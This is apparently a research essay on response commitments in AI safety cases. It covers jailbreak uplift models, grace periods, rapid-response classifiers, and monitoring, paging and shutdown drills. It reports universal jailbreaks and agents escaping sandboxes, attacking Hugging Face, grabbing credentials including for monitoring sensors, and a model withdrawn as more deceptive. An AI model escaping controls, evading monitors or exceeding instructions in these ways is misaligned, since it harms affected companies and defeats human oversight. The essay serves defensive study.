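Both integrals run over all times from zero upwards and average the chance of success over how long different novices persist. In the last equation, the safeguards add E(r) to the time r/Q that a novice would otherwise need to get answers to r requests, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later.

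The paper's second equation contains p_pre(t) where, by the definitions, it should contain p_none(t). This must be a misprint, because R(A_none) is the expected harm if nobody has the assistant.

Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, half of them stop after 10 weeks and half after 20, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Without safeguards, a novice makes five requests a week. Evading the safeguards adds a fifth of a week per request, so 50 requests take 20 weeks instead of 10. (E(r) is fixed here but varies from person to person in the full model.) A novice who spends 20 weeks with the safeguarded assistant therefore has the same chance of success as one who spends 10 weeks without safeguards, and 10 weeks with safeguards are equivalent to five without, which give a 2 percent chance in this example.

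| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 2% | 150 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 700 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 4% | 300 |

The uplift is 300 − 150, or 150 units a year. Without safeguards it would be 550. If the limit L is 400, the developer may release the assistant only with its safeguards. The misprinted equation would give 300 − 700, or −400, which would wrongly imply that the assistant prevents harm.

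The corrected equations can also give a negative uplift. If the safeguards take long enough to evade, p_post falls below p_none. That result assumes novices keep using an assistant that slows them down. In reality they could stop, so a developer should treat a negative result as zero.

### The one-month claim

The developer commits to testing the assistant before release and continuously afterwards. If the tests predict that risk will exceed the limit, the developer commits to correcting the deployment within a month of that prediction. This month is called the grace period. The correction might be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

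To check whether a one-month grace period is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices start attempts at random times. A universal jailbreak then appears, and all the safeguards stop working. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone facing no safeguards. If nobody intervenes, the risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month grace period is short enough.

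But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the grace period starts when the developer identifies the risk. If the developer uses the whole month to respond, it has to find the jailbreak within two months to keep the risk within the limit. If finding it takes three, the risk has already reached the limit by the time the developer finds out, and may stay above it for another month. As with outbreaks and intrusions, detection and response together have to fit into the available time.

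The paper is inconsistent about when the month starts. A footnote describes the month as a stand-in for however long the developer needs to "notice and mitigate" the risk, which would include detection, but in the claim the month starts when the developer identifies the risk. The summary also has the developer acting within a month of identifying risk that is increasing towards the limit, while the full safety case refers to risk "above the threshold". Under the sec­ond wording, the developer could keep its promise and still exceed the limit for a month.

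In the safety case, the developer also forecasts that if the safeguards failed completely today, risk would still be below the limit a month from now. This protects against a jailbreak that the developer discovers immediately. But if the safeguards failed six weeks ago without anyone noticing, the forecast starts from an estimate of today's risk that is already too low. To fix this, the forecast would have to cover both the detection time and the grace period.

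Clymer and colleagues twice call the choice of one month arbitrary. The only evidence they list for the claim is the developer's policy of correcting deployments within a month, although in a footnote they recommend practising the response in drills before release.

The available time also depends on how far below the limit uplift starts. In the invented example, suppose the chances of success rise steadily between the figures given, and a universal jailbreak reaches every novice at once. Uplift then starts at 150 and rises by 25 each week, so it reaches the limit of 400 after ten weeks. If a correction takes four weeks, the developer has six weeks to discover the jailbreak. If the limit were 200, uplift would reach it in two weeks, and the developer would be too late even if it discovered the jailbreak immediately.

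The paper's pseudocode double-counts the progress a novice makes before the jailbreak, which overstates the risk. If the program used for the simulation has the same error, the correct crossing time is longer than three months.

### Repairing safeguards from a few examples

The hypothetical developer retrains its models every day, so it should usually need much less than a month to make a repair. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that quick repairs can work. It proposed that developers stop relying on perfect safeguards and learn to block each new type of jailbreak soon after seeing it.

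They tested five ways of doing this on three language models, including GPT-4o, using six known types of jailbreak. For each type, they gave the defence one or a few successful examples, then measured how often further attacks succeeded. All five methods used another language model to write imitations of each example, up to 1,000 for each type. The best method trained a classifier on the examples, the imitations and ordinary harmless requests.

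Given a single example of each attack type, this method cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the attacks, meant to represent an attacker who adapts, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12 percent without the imitations and about 1.3 percent with the full number. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

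These models and attacks are now old, and the experiment counted examples instead of hours. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it to the user. The results are therefore good evidence that a developer can repair its safeguards once it has found a jailbreak, but they don't show how long finding one would take. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the repair works may design jailbreaks to exploit it.

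### Harms that need only one answer

Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone if a single harmful answer could directly cause substantial harm. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, because the developer can repair the safeguards before much harm accumulates. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats an open question.

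In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI argues that severe harm in cybersecurity and biology requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. If so, an attacker who gets past one barrier may still fail at the next. But an attacker can complete many steps quickly. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers stole data within 72 minutes. A one-month grace period may suit a project that needs months of laboratory work, but an attacker who used a jailbroken model to break into a company could finish before the developer had read the first alert.

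### How long universal jailbreaks take to find

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading AI systems in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported universal jailbreaks for every system AISI had tested, though the effort required varied widely. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same result took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak.

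Developers have protected some subjects much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work developers put into defences. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model will be at least as hard to jailbreak as the last one.

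The time needed to develop a universal jailbreak did not clearly increase in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet, but The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, and planned to continue the search after release.

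The American think tank CNAS (2026), citing the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too narrow a range of requests to count as universal. A safety case would need to define "universal jailbreak" precisely, because its simulation depends on when one appears.

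Even seven hours is a short time for a novice planning a ten-week project. A universal jailbreak also keeps working until someone repairs the safeguards, so the novice does not have to spend those hours again for each request. In the uplift model, E(r) would then be about seven hours however many requests the novice made, and the safeguarded assistant would be almost as dangerous as the unsafeguarded one. To keep E(r) high, the developer has to rely on bans, rapid repairs, and novices being much slower than experts.

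AISI expects novices to take far longer than its own staff. But in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers get tools like this, their skill will matter less. For a safety case, developers should therefore measure how long a novice takes with the best tools in circulation, and repeat the measurement when new ones appear.

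### How long repairs take

There is less evidence about repairs. After AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The test therefore gave no time for a confirmed repair, although it did give one for the attack.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller timeline. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent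 of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

The suspension lasted 19 days, within the one-month grace period. The repair may have taken less time, since Anthropic also had to wait for the government to lift the controls. However, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extremely strong.

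Anthropic withdrew a widely used model on the day it received the order, which is encouraging evidence about response. The case is less informative about detection. An outside report revealed the bypass within three days of release, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The next jailbreak may be more serious, and whoever finds it may be less willing to share it.

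### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak and wants to use or sell it has good reason to keep it secret. A red team that finds a universal jailbreak within hours may not have found the one an attacker is using. If the developer has a 50 percent chance of discovering a hidden jailbreak in any given month, a quarter of hidden jailbreaks will remain undiscovered after two months. To discover 95 percent of them in that time, the developer would need a monthly chance of about 78 percent. Clymer and colleagues give no estimate of this chance, although their conclusion depends on it.

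The best reply is that a private jailbreak helps few people. In the simulation, every novice benefits from a jailbreak as soon as it appears. If only one novice in ten had it in the invented example, uplift would rise from 150 to 190, still far below the limit of 400. A jailbreak that spreads widely enough to push uplift over the limit is also more likely to reach a red-teamer, a journalist or an informant. People who develop jailbreaks usually fail many times first, and the imaginary developer's classifiers log those failures. Peng and colleagues note that users may also try a new jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones, which gives the developer another chance to notice it.

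This reply is fairly strong for a large number of independent novices, but weaker if a small group shares the jailbreak and one success would be catastrophic, because the average over all novices then doesn't reflect the few attempts that are much more dangerous.

Developers could also make it easier to report jailbreaks. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it does not pay for the reports. The imaginary developer in the example pays more for reports than novices offer for jailbreaks on the black market. A real developer that does not pay for reports should expect longer detection times than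 the example allows.

### Answers that users keep

People keep the answers they obtained before a jailbreak was closed. In the invented example, suppose the developer closes the jailbreak after ten weeks, when uplift has just reached 400. Attempts already under way continue at the slower, safeguarded speed, but they don't lose the progress already made. Uplift therefore falls slowly. It is still 300 ten weeks after the repair and takes 20 weeks to return to 150. More than two-thirds of the extra expected harm comes from attempts that end after the repair.

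The repair still helps, since without it uplift would have climbed to 550 and stayed there. In this example, uplift also begins to fall as soon as the jailbreak is closed, so it does not exceed the limit. But the developer should include the months after a repair in its forecast. The published simulation assumes that nobody intervenes, so it does not show how quickly risk would fall after a correction.

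If the developer has records that identify these users, it can take further action, such as banning them or reporting them to the police. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explained that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days with this model so that it can investigate jailbreaks. This would be enough for a jailbreak discovered within a few weeks. If one stayed hidden for two months, the first month's conversations would be gone unless Anthropic had kept them for another reason, and people who used the jailbreak during that month would be harder to trace.

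### Reluctance to restrict access

The argument relies on the developer to withdraw or restrict a profitable product if it cannot repair the safeguards in time. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alarm, when stopping would mainly have meant losing research time. Withdrawing a product would also reduce revenue and anger customers.

Anthropic complied with the order, but in its statement it objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow potential jailbreak. It warned that the same standard would essentially stop all developers from releasing new models. The objection was reasonable because weaker models could do the same things. But a developer facing a dangerous jailbreak would have the same commercial reasons to consider it narrow, and might not know for weeks whether it was.

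Clymer and colleagues can reply that the developer they describe does not have to withdraw anything because of a minor jailbreak. It acts when its estimate of risk approaches a limit it set beforehand, which leaves less to argue about during a crisis. This is an advantage, but the developer also makes the estimate, and small changes to the inputs can keep it below the limit. An outside evaluator could run the risk model instead, or the developer could give a named member of staff the authority to restrict access without approval from the people responsible for sales.

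Anthropic has proposed a draft of a common scale for deciding which jailbreaks are urgent. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could discover the technique. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. To prevent such harm, a developer would have to respond to what the jailbreak makes possible before anyone uses it that way.

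### Numbers that come from experts

Nearly every input to the uplift model except E(r) comes from expert judgement. Nobody has good data on how many novices try to cause a catastrophe each year or how long they persist. Experts may also disagree widely about D, the harm from a successful attempt.

Errors in these numbers affect the time available to respond as well as the level of risk. If the invented example had 20 attempts a year instead of ten, uplift would start at 300, rise by 50 a week once the jailbreak appeared, and reach the limit of 400 in two weeks instead of ten. The developer would still have passed its test before release, but a one-month grace period would be far too long.

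Some of the model's assumptions could also lead it to understate risk. The simulation assumes that a jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, but a widely publicised one might encourage people to try who otherwise would not have. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but novices may share what they learn. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by assuming more attempts than experts expect.

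They also argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none, which is partly persuasive. Without a model, the developer would still have to decide whether a month was short enough, and nobody could see which guesses the decision depended on. But they warn that overly cautious estimates will raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly, so the developer cannot handle the uncertainty by choosing the worst value for every input.

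A more useful approach would be to report how the crossing time changes across the plausible range of each input. If the crossing time stays above three months in nearly all cases, disagreement among the experts barely weakens the argument. If doubling one uncertain input cuts it to two weeks, as in the invented example, the developer needs better evidence about that input, faster detection and repair, or stronger safeguards before release.

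## Response commitments in arguments for training and running AI agents

Developers also make response commitments about agents that misbehave without anyone misusing them. A developer may admit that an agent could break into other companies' systems and that training does not reliably prevent it from trying. The developer can still argue that training or running the agent is acceptable because staff would notice and stop an attack before it did serious harm.

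### Corrections after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could respond if a model turned out to be dangerous after its release. It lists five kinds of deployment correction, which are restrictions on a model that people are already using.

| Kind of restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| Users | Ban an account, or serve only approved customers |
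| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or limit what an agent can do unsupervised |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as a web browser |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, or cut power to the computers that run it |

Developers need the milder options because a shutdown can badly hurt customers who depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many people relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once other businesses have built products on a model. They advise developers to agree in advance with safety-critical customers on a fallback, such as an older model or human operators. Contracts that guarantee a service should also make an exception for emergencies, so that developers aren't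 under pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet the guarantee.

They also want the developer to decide in advance who may order a correction, to have automatic systems act where people would be too slow, and to let any of several people trigger a halt. Their example is Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

In one hypothetical incident, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at about 1 a.m. to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when 3 percent of answers have been marked unsatisfactory. Staff finish their analysis by 5 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team leader shuts the model down without waiting for them.

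The team leader's authority saves hours, but the automatic limit is weaker than it looks because only about one in ten bad answers goes to a person who could complain about it. If the limit applies to all answers, it trips only when about 30 percent of them are bad, even if everyone who can complain does. In the story, the share of bad answers doesn't reach that level until about 3 a.m. A health agency that learns of only a fraction of infections has the same problem.

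The framework covers released models that the developer still controls. It does not work for open-weight models, and it was not written for models in training or testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the definitions in Californian and European law, and it also applies mainly to released models and only in some cases to internal use.

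### Claims tied to measurements

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method used for self-driving cars to keep a safety case up to date. The developer ties claims to safety performance indicators, which it keeps measuring while the system is in use. When an indicator crosses its threshold, software marks the claims that depend on it, and staff have to review them. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They stress that the initial argument still has to be right, especially when the possible harm is severe.

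A claim about response suits this method well. Suppose a developer claims that staff can stop an agent within an hour of an alert, and the indicator is the time they took in the latest drill. If they took three hours, the claim has failed. Until the developer fixes the problem or shows that three hours is fast enough, it has no valid argument for running the agent.

Choosing an indicator for detection is harder. The number of alerts may fall because agents are behaving better or because the monitor has stopped detecting bad behaviour. The developer therefore also needs to plant known examples of bad behaviour and measure how many the monitor catches.

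### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, contains unusually specific response commitments. Automatic detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

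The monitoring is compulsory when models use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. It covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

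The biggest improvement is that responders now pause the tests when in doubt. Going by the times in OpenAI's technical report, they paused the tests more than five hours after the alert on 19 July. If they had paused them 30 minutes after the alert, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

However, staff could follow the rule and still let a dangerous test continue. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish a false alarm from a "benign positive", where the monitor has correctly spotted something that staff had approved, such as a security test. The staff who let the cyber test continue on 27 June might have called that alert a benign positive. To prevent this, OpenAI could require staff to show that the agents are staying within the limits of the test, not just that a test is under way.

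The two half-hours also run one after the other, so a pause could come an hour after the monitoring flags a concern, plus the time staff need to carry it out. Neither half-hour includes the time the monitoring takes to detect a problem. In July, agents posted working credentials from Hugging Face on their message board 26 minutes after the first leak. Even if the monitor had detected the leak immediately, an alert that met the 30-minute goal could have come after hundreds of agents had access to those credentials.

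People can hardly be expected to investigate an unfamiliar attack in 26 minutes. It would be better for the system to pause the run automatically and let staff investigate afterwards. In August, OpenAI was working on a system that would end a test if the people it paged did not respond quickly. This would help if they were asleep, but not if they answered and made the wrong decision.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented the July attack?

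OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, the page would have come by 04:38 UTC on 10 July, which was Thursday evening in San Francisco. Staff who followed the new rule would have paused the run more than 23 hours before the break-in, and the attack would probably have failed or never started.

But OpenAI had already studied the incident used in the test, so the result is much better evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat of the July attack than that it would catch an attack that began differently. Banks face the same problem when they test a fraud detector on the frauds they used to design it.

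The claim is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every run would have paged them before the break-in. In its August post, OpenAI gave the computing cost of its monitoring but no false-alarm rate. Suppose a company has a million agent runs a week and its monitor wrongly pages staff about one in 10,000. Staff would get 100 false pages a week, about one every hour and 40 minutes, day and night. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who get too many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too.

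The July agents were also easy to monitor because they wrote openly about what they were doing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now tests, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A safety case that cites the July attack as evidence that monitoring will work on a later model should include those test results, because a less open model might not have triggered a page.

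Paging staff also does not stop a test. Staff had already let tests continue after earlier warnings, so the value of another warning would have depended on whether they obeyed the pause rule.

### Pausing agents and training

OpenAI has since shown several times that it is willing to stop work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, during employees' trial of a model built for very long tasks. After the model got around its restrictions, the company suspended access, added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it, and later restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its response had worked in one part of the company but failed in another, so a safety case should not use a good record in internal deployment as evidence about research tests.

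A harmless incident involving the same model also shows that a pause cannot undo some actions. The model was instructed to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted them to a public competition. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. If the agent had published stolen passwords instead, taking down the page would not have stopped people who had already seen them from using them.

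The later pauses were larger. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each one before letting it resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra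 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions.

These decisions are evidence that a developer will give up time and money for safety. The August pause also suggests that written commitments can help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the highest level of cyber risk.

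But company leaders can plan a two-week pause over several days, during office hours, with everyone present, so it is a poor test of whether an engineer on duty at 3 a.m. will stop an expensive run within half an hour. The September incident is also ambiguous. An agent got out despite the new controls, so prevention failed, but someone noticed and the company acted. To judge the response, an outsider would need to know when the agent got out, when the monitoring flagged it and when the run stopped.

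### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation.

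Some of these guidelines would strengthen an argument based on response. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, and a priority alert that pages someone and automatically pauses the affected run. It also recommends storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, for example in accounts where data can be written only once. The automatic pause clearly improves on the August rule, which lets the run continue while staff investigate.

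The guidelines also partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases mostly come after development, because a case that the developer has to make before it continues training can still change how the model is trained. They do not cover internal or external deployment, so a developer needs a separate argument for those. thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them.

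By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new environment to find weaknesses, and that the results included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

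Cutting off internet access makes the argument depend less on staff responding quickly, because an agent that first has to break through several barriers gives the monitor more chances to detect it and people more time to act. This is closer to the priorities in nuclear safety, where response backs up prevention. But OpenAI still needs to be able to respond, since its own models found ways through barriers that its engineers had just strengthened.

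### Commitments at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered models that could help people build weapons. It required the company to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing the risk of catastrophe. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a safety case review before the company released a model that had reached certain dangerous capabilities, and before some large-scale internal uses. It also proposed automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning once the model might be able to undermine human control.

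Neither document gave a deadline in minutes or hours. In one respect Anthropic's standard was better than OpenAI's, because "promptly enough" depends on how fast the harm develops. A fixed deadline such as 30 minutes may be far too long for one attack and needlessly short for another. But nobody can run a drill to check whether staff respond promptly enough until someone sets a time limit. A good safety case would estimate the time available to respond to each kind of harm and set a deadline within it.

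Anthropic more recently promised to start deploying fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. That promise concerns misuse by customers, so it would not help with an agent that went astray in Anthropic's own tests, as three of its models did in 2026.

### How the links multiply

Suppose a developer claims that it would stop an agent before serious harm. An alert has to fire, the people who receive it have to understand it, the information has to reach someone with the authority to act, and that person has to stop every copy in time. With invented numbers, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

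| Step | Chance of success | Chance for the whole chain if this step rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| An alert fires | 90% | 50% |
| Staff understand it | 80% | 56% |
| It reaches someone with authority | 90% | 50% |
| They stop every copy in time | 70% | 64% |

The whole chain works only 45 percent of the time, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 is about 0.45. The developer would fail to stop more than half of such incidents, even though each step works at least 70 percent of the time. Improving the monitor until it misses only one attack in 100 raises the total to just 50 percent, while making the shutdown that reliable raises it to 64 percent. Without a better shutdown, the total can never exceed 70 percent, however reliable the other steps are. Four equally reliable steps would each have to work about 97.4 percent of the time for the whole chain to fail only one time in ten, the failure rate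 that Britain's workplace safety regulator considers typical for a plant operator.

The last step is especially hard when there are many agents. If staff had to stop each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board separately, and each attempt worked 99.9 percent of the time, they would stop them all only about 30 percent of the time. A control that acts on all the agents at once, such as cutting off the computers that run the model, avoids this problem. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or test.

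A second chain helps only if it fails for different reasons. Suppose one monitor reads the agents' reasoning, another watches the network, and each has its own response team. If each chain fails in 10 percent of incidents and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent. If both chains also rely on the same paging system, which is out of action in 5 percent of incidents, the developer fails to stop about 6 percent of incidents, mostly because of the paging system.

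The shared cause can be a belief as well as a machine. If everyone on duty assumes that strange activity during a cyber test is part of the test, they will ignore the alerts even if ten monitors raise them. An agent can also create a shared cause by attacking the monitoring and shutdown tools together, and the July agents found credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors. A developer should therefore keep the access needed for monitoring and shutdown out of agents' reach, and test that agents cannot get it.

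### Replays, test alarms and shutdown drills

A developer can test the monitor by replaying past incidents. After suspending its long-task model, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But the model did not always misbehave in the same way, and OpenAI could not recreate every situation exactly. A high score could also be partly luck because the set was small.

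Replays would be more convincing if the developer hid some incidents from the monitor's designers or used incidents from other companies. The developer should also mix the incidents with ordinary runs to measure false alarms. Even then, a replay tests only whether an alert fires.

An unannounced test alarm can check the next two steps. The developer creates a harmless record that looks like a serious incident and sends it through the normal system at a random hour. Observers record when someone answers, what that person thinks is happening, and when somebody with authority decides to pause. Staff should learn that it was a test only after they have decided. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly test its controls, which is useful, but a probe that no person has to answer doesn't test how staff respond.

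A strong claim needs many such tests to support it. Staff who fail one time in ten would still pass 28 tests in a row slightly more than 5 percent of the time, so a developer needs 29 successes without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in ten. To show that the rate is below one in 100, it needs 299, which would take nearly six years at one test a week. By then, the staff and the models would have changed. A developer that claims its staff fail much less often than one time in ten is therefore probably relying on judgement rather than drills.

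Frequent test alarms may lead staff to treat real alerts as tests. The simplest solution is for staff to respond to every alert as if it were real, including by pausing the run. This wastes some computing time, but staff who mistake a real attack for a drill will still stop it.

Shutdown drills test the last step. Before the drill, a separate team could start harmless, marked agents in several parts of the company's systems, including on older model versions that few people use. The responders would then have to find and stop them all within the available time. Such a drill before July might have shown OpenAI how long it would take to find every copy.

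The developer should also report the slowest drills, because an average can hide them. If staff stop the agents in 20 minutes in four drills out of five but take four hours in the fifth, the average is just over an hour. If they have two hours to respond, that average looks fast enough, even though they were too slow in one drill out of five. OpenAI could test its response under more realistic conditions by running some of the attacks on its own training environment without telling the staff on duty, and publishing how far the agents got before someone stopped them.

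## Society's ability to respond as a reason to allow or forbid a technology

A developer that cannot promise to stop its own model may still argue for releasing it on the grounds that the rest of society will absorb or stop the harm. Some biologists use the same reasoning to oppose building mirror bacteria, because they think nobody could cope with an escape. Both arguments depend on what hospitals, companies and governments can do, and how soon.

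### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages. Adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the last three, by making dangerous use harder or costlier (avoidance), making it less likely to cause harm (defence), and limiting the damage if it does (remedy).

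Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and keep some false documents on its servers so that a foreign buyer cannot trust the stolen ones. Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three larger threats:

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
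|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made fakes mislead voters | Make election interference a crime | Use tools that detect AI-made content | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Terrorists use AI to attack vital services | Agree internationally to track and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and fix flaws | Keep backup power and rehearse repairs |
| AI systems take over high-stakes decisions | Limit automation in some roles | Require human oversight | Remove harmful AI systems from their posts |

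They offer these as illustrations and do not claim that any would work. The last remedy looks the weakest, because it assumes people still have the power to remove the systems. Many of the others, such as backup power, help only if someone has paid for them before the attack.

Society also has to keep choosing new measures as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing threats and possible responses, implementing some of those responses, and measuring the results. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They also point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, which is a reason to doubt that it will adapt quickly to AI.

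Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt to AI mainly because capabilities get cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments cannot supervise every small developer who can afford a model as capable as the previous year's best. But Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models. A developer who cites them in support of releasing a dangerous model would still have to show that defences against that particular danger exist.

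### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that defenders have a limited time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. She calls this period an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability appearing in the best models and reaching widely available ones.

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is replying to people who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

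Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting sooner when that will happen. Toner supports both, including short delays before open-weight releases.

Several groups have estimated the length of the buffer by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, identified the earlier closed model that each open model matched. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short hacking tasks. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

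| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
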